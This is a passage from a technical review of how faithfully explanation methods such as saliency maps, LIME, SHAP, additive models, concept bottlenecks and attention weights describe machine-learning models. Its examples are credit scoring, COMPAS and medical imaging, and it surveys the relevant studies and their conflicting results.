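In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model instead of the input. A saliency map shows an attribution for an image by highlighting its pixels. The researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. If a method's maps stay the same, they cannot reflect what the network learned.

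Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any model. A viewer could easily mistake the outline of a bird for an explanation of the answer "bird". Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the attributions changed almost at once.

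A companion test trains a network to memorise training data with shuffled labels. If a method highlights the same parts of a scan whether the network learned from the real diagnoses or the shuffled ones, it isn't explaining the link between scans and diagnoses.

These checks can catch gross failures, but they rank methods poorly. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that maps of pure noise get excellent scores, because two unrelated noise patterns never resemble each other. They also found that randomising the upper layers changes some networks less than expected. The early layers still ignore the same parts of the image, and a faithful map should show that. In a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it ranked below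 them in the randomisation check.

Even a failed check may reflect the task as much as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images. A method that fails should be tested again on a different task before anyone discards it.

### Models and datasets with known drivers

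The most direct approach is to apply an explanation method to a model whose workings are already known. Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic models, mentioned in the previous section, are sums of terms that each use one or a few features, so a program can calculate every term's true contribution. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) later applied the same test to models trained on real data. When a term combined several features, they summed the method's attributions for those features before comparing the total with the term's true contribution.

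Their error measure is 0 when the attributions are in the right proportions and 1 when they are unrelated to the true contributions. These are some of the results for a model that adds up smooth curves and for a neural network with a similar additive structure:

| Data | Model | LIME error | SHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | Curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
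| FICO (home credit) | Curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |

The test's design nearly guarantees that SHAP looks almost perfect. In a model that is a sum of terms, the marginal SHAP values of the features in a term add up to that term's contribution minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing. Their test also doesn't examine how SHAP divides an interaction between features, and that division is what made Models A and B look identical. LIME is at a disadvantage because it fits a slope near the applicant, and that slope times the feature's value need not equal the contribution of a curved term.

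The study also shows a weakness in a safeguard that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed for LIME, which was to show users how closely the small model reproduces the original model's outputs. A method can produce numbers that add up to nearly the right output while assigning importance to the wrong features. Across the datasets and models, the rank correlation between how closely a method reproduced the outputs and how faithful it was ranged from 0.2 to 1.

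Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, checked explanations against the exact formulas in a common type of neural network. Such a network splits the possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each, which software can extract for any input. They trained versions with between 11 and 634 regions on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and tested explanations for 50 cases. Faithfulness fell as the number of regions grew. With 634 regions, LIME's ranking had the correct feature in only 12.8% of the top five positions, and SHAP's in 18.8%. That network was badly overfitted, meaning it had learned noise in its training data, so a careful lender would have chosen a simpler one.

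Sun and colleagues also tested models that add up one curve per feature, and their results conflict with those of Carmichael and Scheirer. SHAP's rank correlation with the exact reading ranged from −0.01 to 0.77 across nine datasets. The results differ partly because Sun and colleagues compared rankings, while Carmichael and Scheirer compared sizes. The two teams probably also disagreed on whether the right answer was a feature's slope or its contribution relative to the average. In their earlier paper, Carmichael and Scheirer objected to using slopes as the right answer, because a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution.

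Another option is to invent the data. Katakam generated sets of 5,000 cases with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label, and trained a neural network on each set. The table shows how well the methods' rankings matched the true ones (rank correlation) and how much of the attribution went to irrelevant features:

| | LIME, rank correlation | SHAP, rank correlation | LIME, share on irrelevant features | SHAP, share on irrelevant features |
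|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear data | 0.696 | 0.642 | 17% | 16% |
| Data with interactions | 0.230 | 0.466 | 63% | 50% |

Katakam's own method did best on the data with interactions, at 0.534. The answer key for those data multiplies each feature's slope by its value, and Katakam's method has a similar form, which may have helped it.

A deeper problem is that the key describes the rule behind the data, which may not be the rule the network learned. A model can ignore the cue that researchers planted and rely on something else. Katakam's networks fitted their training cases perfectly, including the noise, so they may have used some of the irrelevant features. A faithful explanation would then have to list those features. Katakam scored only the cases that the network predicted correctly, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The figures are good evidence that LIME and SHAP struggle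 to recover interactions in data, but weaker evidence of how badly they describe a model.

### When explanation methods disagree

Most people who use these methods have no known correct explanation to check against, so they compare methods instead. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when methods listed different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Few worried about differences in the numbers themselves, which they didn't consider comparable.

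Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a classifier of news articles, among the top 11 words, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. LIME and SHAP agreed closely, however, on photographs divided into large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

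In another study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input, a simpler method, 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. About another third cited a match with their own intuition, so participants often judged faithfulness by plausibility. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

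Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, explain that a feature is important in LIME if small changes to it change the output, and in SHAP if its difference from the background data changes the output. For the applicant on exactly average income in the linear example earlier, SHAP correctly gives income an attribution of zero and LIME correctly gives it a clear negative slope.

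Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because developers can train a model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control how much the methods disagree when training a model. Developers can also deliberately make attributions look harmless, so an auditor should not clear a model based on attribution charts alone.

### When faithfulness metrics disagree

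The tests can disagree too. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method that ranked best on one metric often ranked worst on another. They recommend reporting several metrics and where they disagree. Reporting the disagreements is honest, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one explanation.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the metrics apply to an explanation that picks out a few features:

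sufficiency = original score − score with only those features

comprehensiveness = original score − score without those features

A good explanation has a low sufficiency figure, because the chosen features nearly reproduce the score by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness figure, because the score falls sharply without them. The remaining metric, infidelity, applies to attributions. It is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how changes to the inputs will affect the score.

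A small example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a model gives 0.4 for a steady income and 0.6 for having no arrears, but the 0.6 only counts if the applicant also has a long credit history. An applicant with all three scores 1. One explanation names steady income as the main reason and another names the absence of arrears:

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
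|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No arrears | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Steady income ranks higher on sufficiency, while having no arrears ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Both rankings are correct, because income contributes more when it is the only thing known, but the applicant would lose more by falling into arrears than by losing the steady income.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately reflects the model" does not fully specify a test. Anyone measuring this must also decide which inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these decisions. For example, an applicant who wants to know which fact to protect needs a measure like comprehensiveness.

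Shanklin and colleagues present a case study of US lenders, who must give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. To choose these reasons, one bank has proposed ranking lists of a fixed length by their average contribution under a version of SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting justifies some choices in this procedure and leaves others open. A lender that reports a high faithfulness score should therefore say which metric it used and why that metric suits the refusal notice.

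### Confidence intervals for attributions

Attributions are estimates, even after the method and metric are chosen. *φ-Table* (2025) lists what can change them, including the random changes made to the inputs, the choice of background data and the fitting of the model. A bar of +2 points might be +1 or +3 with a different sample, but a typical chart doesn't show this uncertainty.

Most recent work on this problem concerns averages over many people. A common measure of a feature's overall importance is its average absolute SHAP value, and Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that no method existed for putting a valid confidence interval around it. Averaging the SHAP values calculated from a fitted model carries the model's errors into the average, and these errors don't shrink fast enough as the data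 grow for the usual interval to be valid. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the main part of the error. Because the absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero, they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

Their intervals are for marginal SHAP and describe the real relationship between features and outcome rather than one lender's model. For the conditional version, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that the software packages shapr and xplainfi still provide no intervals with established coverage, meaning a known chance of containing the true value.

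A loan officer needs to know the range of each feature's attribution for one applicant. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives these ranges for models built from decision trees. It also separates features that stay important under a given amount of uncertainty from those that don't. For example, it could show that missed payments matter throughout their range, while income's attribution might be zero.

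No such interval covers the choice of explanation method, so a narrow range doesn't mean that another method would agree.

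## Whether interpretable models explain themselves faithfully

A lender can avoid the risk of an unfaithful post hoc explanation by using a model that people can read directly, so that the loan officer sees the rule that produces the score. This intrinsic explanation can't misstate the calculation, but the officer can still misread it. Some models that look readable also pass information through parts that nobody can read.

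### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with a lender's model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a loan officer can't tell which applicants those are.

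An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be linked to race only because age and criminal history are correlated with it. Conditional SHAP can mislead in a similar way when it attributes part of a prediction to a savings account that the model ignores.

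This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual can be exactly true for one applicant without describing anything else about the model. Rudin instead objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the score with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this, but a readable model would let them see what it leaves out.

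Short models are also easier to check for data errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better, for tables of meaningful features such as income and age. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and explain it, yet readable models performed just as well, and Rudin's team won a prize with one. Both cases come from Rudin's own work, and they show that readable models can match black boxes but not how often this happens.

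Rudin also suggests why interpretable models might often be as accurate as black boxes. Limited data usually fit many different models about equally well, and a large enough collection of these good models, called a Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one. Finding the simple model can take heavy computation and skilled analysts, and a company that publishes it can no longer sell it as a secret. Rudin therefore proposes that regulators ban black boxes from some high-stakes uses when an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

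### Point scores, rule lists and correlated features

Rudin gives the example of a five-line scoring system for reoffending. It adds points for prior arrests and for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50%, and 2 means 73.1%. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but an extra point doesn't always raise the risk by the same amount. Going from 0 to 1 raises it by 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 7.

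A rule list is even shorter. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. For data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a list that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Under this list, the prediction for someone with three prior offences changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on their 24th birthday. This describes the model correctly, but it is not evidence that a person's risk of arrest drops suddenly at 24.

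Correlated features make coefficients hard to interpret. A coefficient gives the change in the output when one feature rises by one unit and all the others stay the same. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a linear model of New York apartment prices that gave the total number of rooms a negative weight. The model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms, so the negative weight corrected for the overlap and did not mean that larger homes sell for less.

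The data may also not determine how to divide weight between correlated features. The bank in the previous section records both salaries and employers' deposits, which nearly always match. A score that gives four points for a good salary, one that gives four for good deposits, and one that gives two for each will rank almost everybody identically, but an officer would read three different accounts of what matters. The scores would also disagree about an applicant whose employer pays partly in cash.

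### Additive models that disagree

A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

raw score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + …

The officer finds the applicant's income on the first curve, reads off the curve's height at that point, does the same for the other features and adds up the results. Some versions also include a few pairs of features, each drawn as a heat map.

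For yes/no predictions, the model usually converts the raw score into a probability, so the heights of the curves are not in percentage points. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) points out that with three or more possible outcomes, the conversion can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose a model chooses between approving, refusing and referring an application, and all three outcomes start at 33%. If a long credit history adds 1 to the raw score for referral and 3 to the raw score for approval, the probability of referral falls to 11%, even though the curve for referral went up.

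*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms for fitting generalized additive models on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data, three additive models had similar accuracy, but one showed no effect of race while another showed a strong one. Length of stay also made no difference in one model but steeply raised the predicted risk in another.

Each set of curves is faithful to its own model, so an auditor can rely on a lender's curves to see how that lender's model treats race, provided the auditor also checks for proxies. Chang and colleagues warn that algorithms that favour few features can leave race out and put its effect into a correlated feature such as postcode. They found that an algorithm that spreads effects across more features was better at revealing possible bias. But if someone wants to know whether race predicts reoffending in the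 data, the answer will depend on the software used to fit the model.

This complicates Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set. If the data allow many good models, they may also allow many readable ones that explain the predictions differently. Rudin accepts this and thinks it gives experts more freedom to choose a model they understand, but a lender could use the same freedom to choose the model that looks least objectionable.

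Readable curves do help people find faults in data. In records from intensive care, Chang and colleagues saw the predicted risk of death drop sharply where a measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen was exactly 332. Doctors usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. Two of the three most accurate additive models showed the drop. The third used smooth curves that could not bend sharply enough, so its curve was distorted around that value.

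### One model drawn in several ways

Adding pairs of features creates another problem, because the same model can then have several sets of curves. For example, Model A from earlier outputs 1 only for an applicant with both a steady income (a = 1) and no arrears (b = 1), so its output is the product ab. A lender could draw it with two flat curves and a heat map in which one corner is 1 and the rest are 0. The reader would conclude that the features matter only in combination.

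If each input is 1 half of the time, independently of the other, the same product can also take this form:

ab = 0.25 + 0.5(a − 0.5) + 0.5(b − 0.5) + (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5)

Now each feature has an effect of its own, and the interaction is what remains:

| Steady income | No arrears | Constant | Income effect | Arrears effect | Interaction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |
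| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The two drawings give the same output for every applicant, so an accuracy test cannot distinguish them. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses this function as its opening example. A feature's effect can even change sign between versions. *SCAN* (2026) notes that x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2), so x₁'s own effect is positive in the first version and negative in the second.

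The remedy is a rule that fixes the split. The functional ANOVA decomposition requires every interaction to average zero along each of its features, which means it can contain nothing that a single feature could account for. Lengerich and colleagues describe a procedure that gets there by moving averages. For Model A, it starts from the heat map with a single 1:

1. Average the heat map over arrears for each income value. The averages are 0 without a steady income and 0.5 with one. Subtract them from the heat map and add them to the income curve.
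2. Average what is left over income for each arrears value. This gives −0.25 and +0.25, which move to the arrears curve.
3. Subtract the income curve's own average, 0.25, and make it the constant.

The result is the table above. Anyone who applies the rule to the same model and the same population will get these numbers.

The population matters because the procedure averages over it. Suppose 90% of applicants have a steady income and 90% have no arrears, and the two are still independent. The constant becomes 0.81, and for an applicant with both, each feature adds 0.09 and the interaction only 0.01. The interaction's share of the variation in the model's outputs falls from a third to about 5%, although the model hasn't changed. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) also states that the decomposition depends on the choice of population, and uses the distribution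 of the observed data. A chart should therefore specify which applicants it averages over, just as a SHAP chart should specify its background data.

Correlated inputs make the split harder to interpret. When inputs are independent, the variation due to each part adds up to the total, but *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that this way of fitting additive models fails when inputs are correlated. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) describes earlier work that adds constraints to make the split unique again, provided the data meet certain conditions.

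Lengerich and colleagues showed that the ambiguity matters on real data. In models of the COMPAS data, their procedure changed the individual effects a lot, and the choice of population changed the size and occasionally the sign of those effects. In a model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude originally showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After the procedure moved the separate effects of latitude and longitude out of the heat map, it no longer showed high prices there.

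### Concepts that carry hidden information

Curves don't work for X-rays, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people recognise, then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. In the main example of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network detects signs such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray and uses them to grade arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that concept and get a new grade. The paper reports errors comparable to those of ordinary networks.

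A concept's score is usually a number such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept. Researchers call this problem leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that included no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network that saw only the two concept scores still got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which helped identify the digit.

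In this experiment, the concept network had not been trained on the odd-or-even task, whereas training both stages together directly rewards passing on extra information. Rounding each score to yes or no reduces this leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could carry more information about the data than expected.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the aggressiveness score. If it does, and a doctor corrects that score, the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the tumour's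 appearance.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally good at predicting both concepts and outcomes. In one pair, they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model then matched a version trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. They trace leakage to several causes, including too little emphasis on the concepts in training, an incomplete list of concepts, and concept scores that can hold more detail than a yes or no. Newer models that represent each concept with a long list of numbers predict better, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may leak more and be harder to interpret.

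*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to meaningful parts of the input. This evidence is weaker because it comes from post hoc methods, which may not be faithful themselves.

Correcting only some concepts can also do harm. Suppose a model adds up two concepts, "secure job" and "careful spending". For one applicant it wrongly marks the job as secure and the spending as careless, so the errors cancel out and the total is right. An officer who corrects only the job makes the total wrong. Such partial corrections are likely when a model has hundreds of concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. One of the researchers, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, had argued elsewhere that leakage is harmless if the model keeps all the relevant information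 and stores the information about each concept in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can increase the error by any amount even when these conditions hold almost exactly. In their experiments, training the model with a penalty for corrections that make predictions worse substantially reduced the harm without losing accuracy.

### Prototypes and human similarity

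A prototype network explains an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. Rudin, who helped to develop these networks, shows one that identifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow. The network compares areas of the photograph with stored examples of a sparrow's head, throat and feathers, and calculates

evidence for sparrow = Σ weight × similarity to each prototype

The network predicts the species with the most evidence, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box models they were derived from.

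But the network calculates similarity from internal measurements it learned in training, while a viewer sees two pictures and decides for themselves why they match. The network may be comparing colour where the viewer sees the shape of a beak, or it may be responding to blur. Rudin is cautious about this, writing in a caption that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with another head. Changing the colour of the area and checking whether the similarity falls would show whether the network relies on colour, and post hoc explanations need the same kind of test.

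### The dispute over attention

Many language and image models use attention weights. At each attention step, a language model gives the words weights that add up to 1, multiplies the numbers representing each word by its weight, and adds up the results. The weights look like a ready-made explanation because a word with a large weight seems to be a reason for the output.

A simplified case shows why a model's weights may not faithfully explain its result. Suppose a model reads an applicant's letter and represents each word by a single number for risk: 0.8 for "lost", 0.8 for "job" and 0.1 for "March". With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.66. Swapping the weights of "lost" and "job" gives the same sum, although a chart of the weights would now show "job" as the main reason instead of "lost". Such swaps are more likely to leave the result unchanged in real models, because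 earlier steps mix information from neighbouring words, so the number stored for "job" may already reflect that the applicant lost it. A large weight also contributes nothing if the word's number is zero.

Critics of attention as explanation argue that attention weights can't be the reason for an output if very different weights would produce the same one. Defenders reply that the model did use these weights, and that having another way to reach the same output doesn't invalidate the one it used. Both points are correct. The weights faithfully record one step of the calculation, but ranking words by their importance to the output requires evidence from outside that step, such as how the output changes when a word is deleted.

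Attention maps for images have the same gap, because they show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network did with them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

For tables of data, recent work mostly supports Rudin's view that interpretable models lose little accuracy. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, cite several earlier comparisons in which additive models performed about as well as black boxes. They also trained 92 versions of an additive model of bicycle rentals, varying the number of features and interactions and the level of detail in the curves. All 92 explained at least 83% of the variation in rentals, so a lender in a similar position could simplify its charts considerably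 before losing much accuracy.

A model that predicts only slightly worse on average can predict much worse for some groups. Chang and colleagues compared a sparse additive model, which relies on few features, with one that uses more. On US census data, the sparse model's prediction loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the COMPAS data, its loss was only 0.5% higher overall but 6% higher for Asian defendants, though this last figure is less certain because there were only 31 of them.

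For images, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the concepts it uses. Verghese and colleagues note that models restricted to an incomplete list of concepts tend to predict worse, and that developers have responded by adding channels for other information. These channels restore the accuracy but hide part of the model's reasoning again.

### What people do with a readable model

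A model can be readable and accurate without helping its users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two features and others one with eight. Within each group, half saw how the model calculated its prediction and half saw only the result. The two-feature model was simple:

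price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same details and predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences in behaviour.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better than the rest at guessing the model's output, a task known as forward simulation, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst. But people who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although the experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more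 accurate than the participants.

The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it at about $1.5 million because every bathroom counted for $350,000. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked out what had gone wrong. In fact, these participants corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it. The later experiments looked for the reason:

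| Experiment | People | What was new | Correcting the overpriced apartment when the formula was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half were warned about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

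Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a line of text pointing out the combination removed the disadvantage. The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone wants it. The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, so loan officers who use the same scoring rule every day might do better.

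Letting people choose their own readable model has not yet been shown to help either. Rosenberger and colleagues asked 108 people with management experience to draw business lessons from an additive model of bicycle rentals. One group received versions matched to their ratings of earlier charts, and the other received random versions. Tastes varied, and the 53 people in the matched group ended up with 44 different versions. Their lessons averaged 1.82 out of 6 for quality, compared with 1.88 in the random group, and most of them just described the curves. Both groups still rated their models as highly useful. Nobody in the study worked with a black box, so the study can't show whether readable curves are better than none.

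## How the encoding of the inputs changes an explanation

Even for a readable model, somebody has to decide before training how to encode the information about people. A bank can record an applicant's age in years or in bands, and their occupation as one feature or as fifteen yes/no columns. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how conventional scorecards sort credit use, late payments and the age of the credit file into categories before awarding points. An attribution describes the effect of a feature in one encoding, but readers usually take it as a statement about the person's age or job.

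### Why age bands can shrink an attribution

Suppose a lender's model calculates

predicted risk (%) = 35 − 0.5 × age + 4 × missed payments

The background data contain five applicants aged 22, 36, 40, 44 and 58, who have missed one payment on average. An analyst explains the predictions with exact ages, then again with two age bands, under 50 and 50 or over. The model needs a number, so the analyst gives it the median age in each band, which is 38 or 58. The model stays the same. Because it is linear, each SHAP attribution is still the effect per unit times the distance from the average, but the average age has moved from 40 to 42:

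| Exact age | Age attribution (points) | Age after banding | Age attribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | +9 | 38 | +2 |
| 36 | +2 | 38 | +2 |
| 40 | 0 | 38 | +2 |
| 44 | −2 | 38 | +2 |
| 58 | −9 | 58 | −8 |

The youngest applicant has missed two payments, which adds 4 points. Replacing exact ages with bands changes the main reason for this applicant's high risk from age to missed payments. Banding can also enlarge an attribution, as for the 40-year-old, or reverse its sign, as for the 44-year-old.

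The right chart uses the ages as the model received them when it scored the applicant. If the lender's model uses exact ages, it put the 22-year-old's risk at 32%, and the banded chart explains a 24% prediction that the applicant never got. If the lender had trained the model on bands, the model would receive the same age input for a 22-year-old and a 44-year-old, and a small attribution to age would be correct.

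### A fall from first place to fifth

Hwang and colleagues measured these effects in their 2025 paper using two sets of US census records from Virginia. One task was to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000, from 8 features. The other was to predict whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance, from 16 features. For both tasks they used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

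In one case, researchers kept an income model fixed and sorted age into 12 equally wide bands, using the median age in each. Age fell from first to fifth place in one person's SHAP chart. According to the caption, its attribution dropped from 0.99 to 0.37, but the first figure is −0.59 in the paper's text.

Other tests used a new model trained for each way of grouping ages into bands. Age generally became more important as the number of bands grew. Replacing exact ages with 5 or 10 bands moved age by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. But a model trained on bands has less information about age, so part of the change is in the model's behaviour, and SHAP may be reporting that part correctly.

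Anyone who wants a protected feature such as age to look unimportant can look for an encoding that has this effect.

### Categories split into columns

Hwang and colleagues used one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with a yes/no column for every category. This made the lists longer than eight entries, so a feature could move 20 places. A single feature can produce many columns. For example, in the income task, which *Retiring Adult* (2021) defined, place of birth covers most countries and individual US states.

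One-hot encoding can also split the contribution of one fact between two bars in a chart. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a low risk of lung cancer for a non-smoker. The chart may attribute the low risk both to "smoker = yes" being false and to "smoker = no" being true.

When a feature is split into several columns, analysts often add up the columns' Shapley values to get one attribution for the feature. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) showed that this sum generally differs from the attribution the undivided feature would get, because splitting a feature increases the number of inputs among which the prediction is divided. Converting age from years to months doesn't change the attributions, provided the analyst adjusts the model's formula to match.

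Model A from earlier shows how this happens. SHAP gave steady income and no arrears 0.375 each, because either input adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Now split the arrears record into "arrears = yes" and "arrears = no". Under the conditional treatment, revealing either column reveals the other. Income comes after at least one of them in two orders out of three, so its attribution becomes

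(0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.417

The two arrears columns get 0.167 each, for a total of only 0.333. Income's bar is now two and a half times as long as either arrears bar. Revealing both columns together, as one player, brings income and arrears back to 0.375 each. Amoukou and colleagues recommend this grouping. In one of their simulated examples, the sum of the separate columns' attributions often had the opposite sign to the attribution of the undivided feature.

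Numerical features can need grouping too. Sudjianto and Burakov combine a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit and changing only one of them would create an impossible record. But a refused applicant can't tell from a single bar for all three whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

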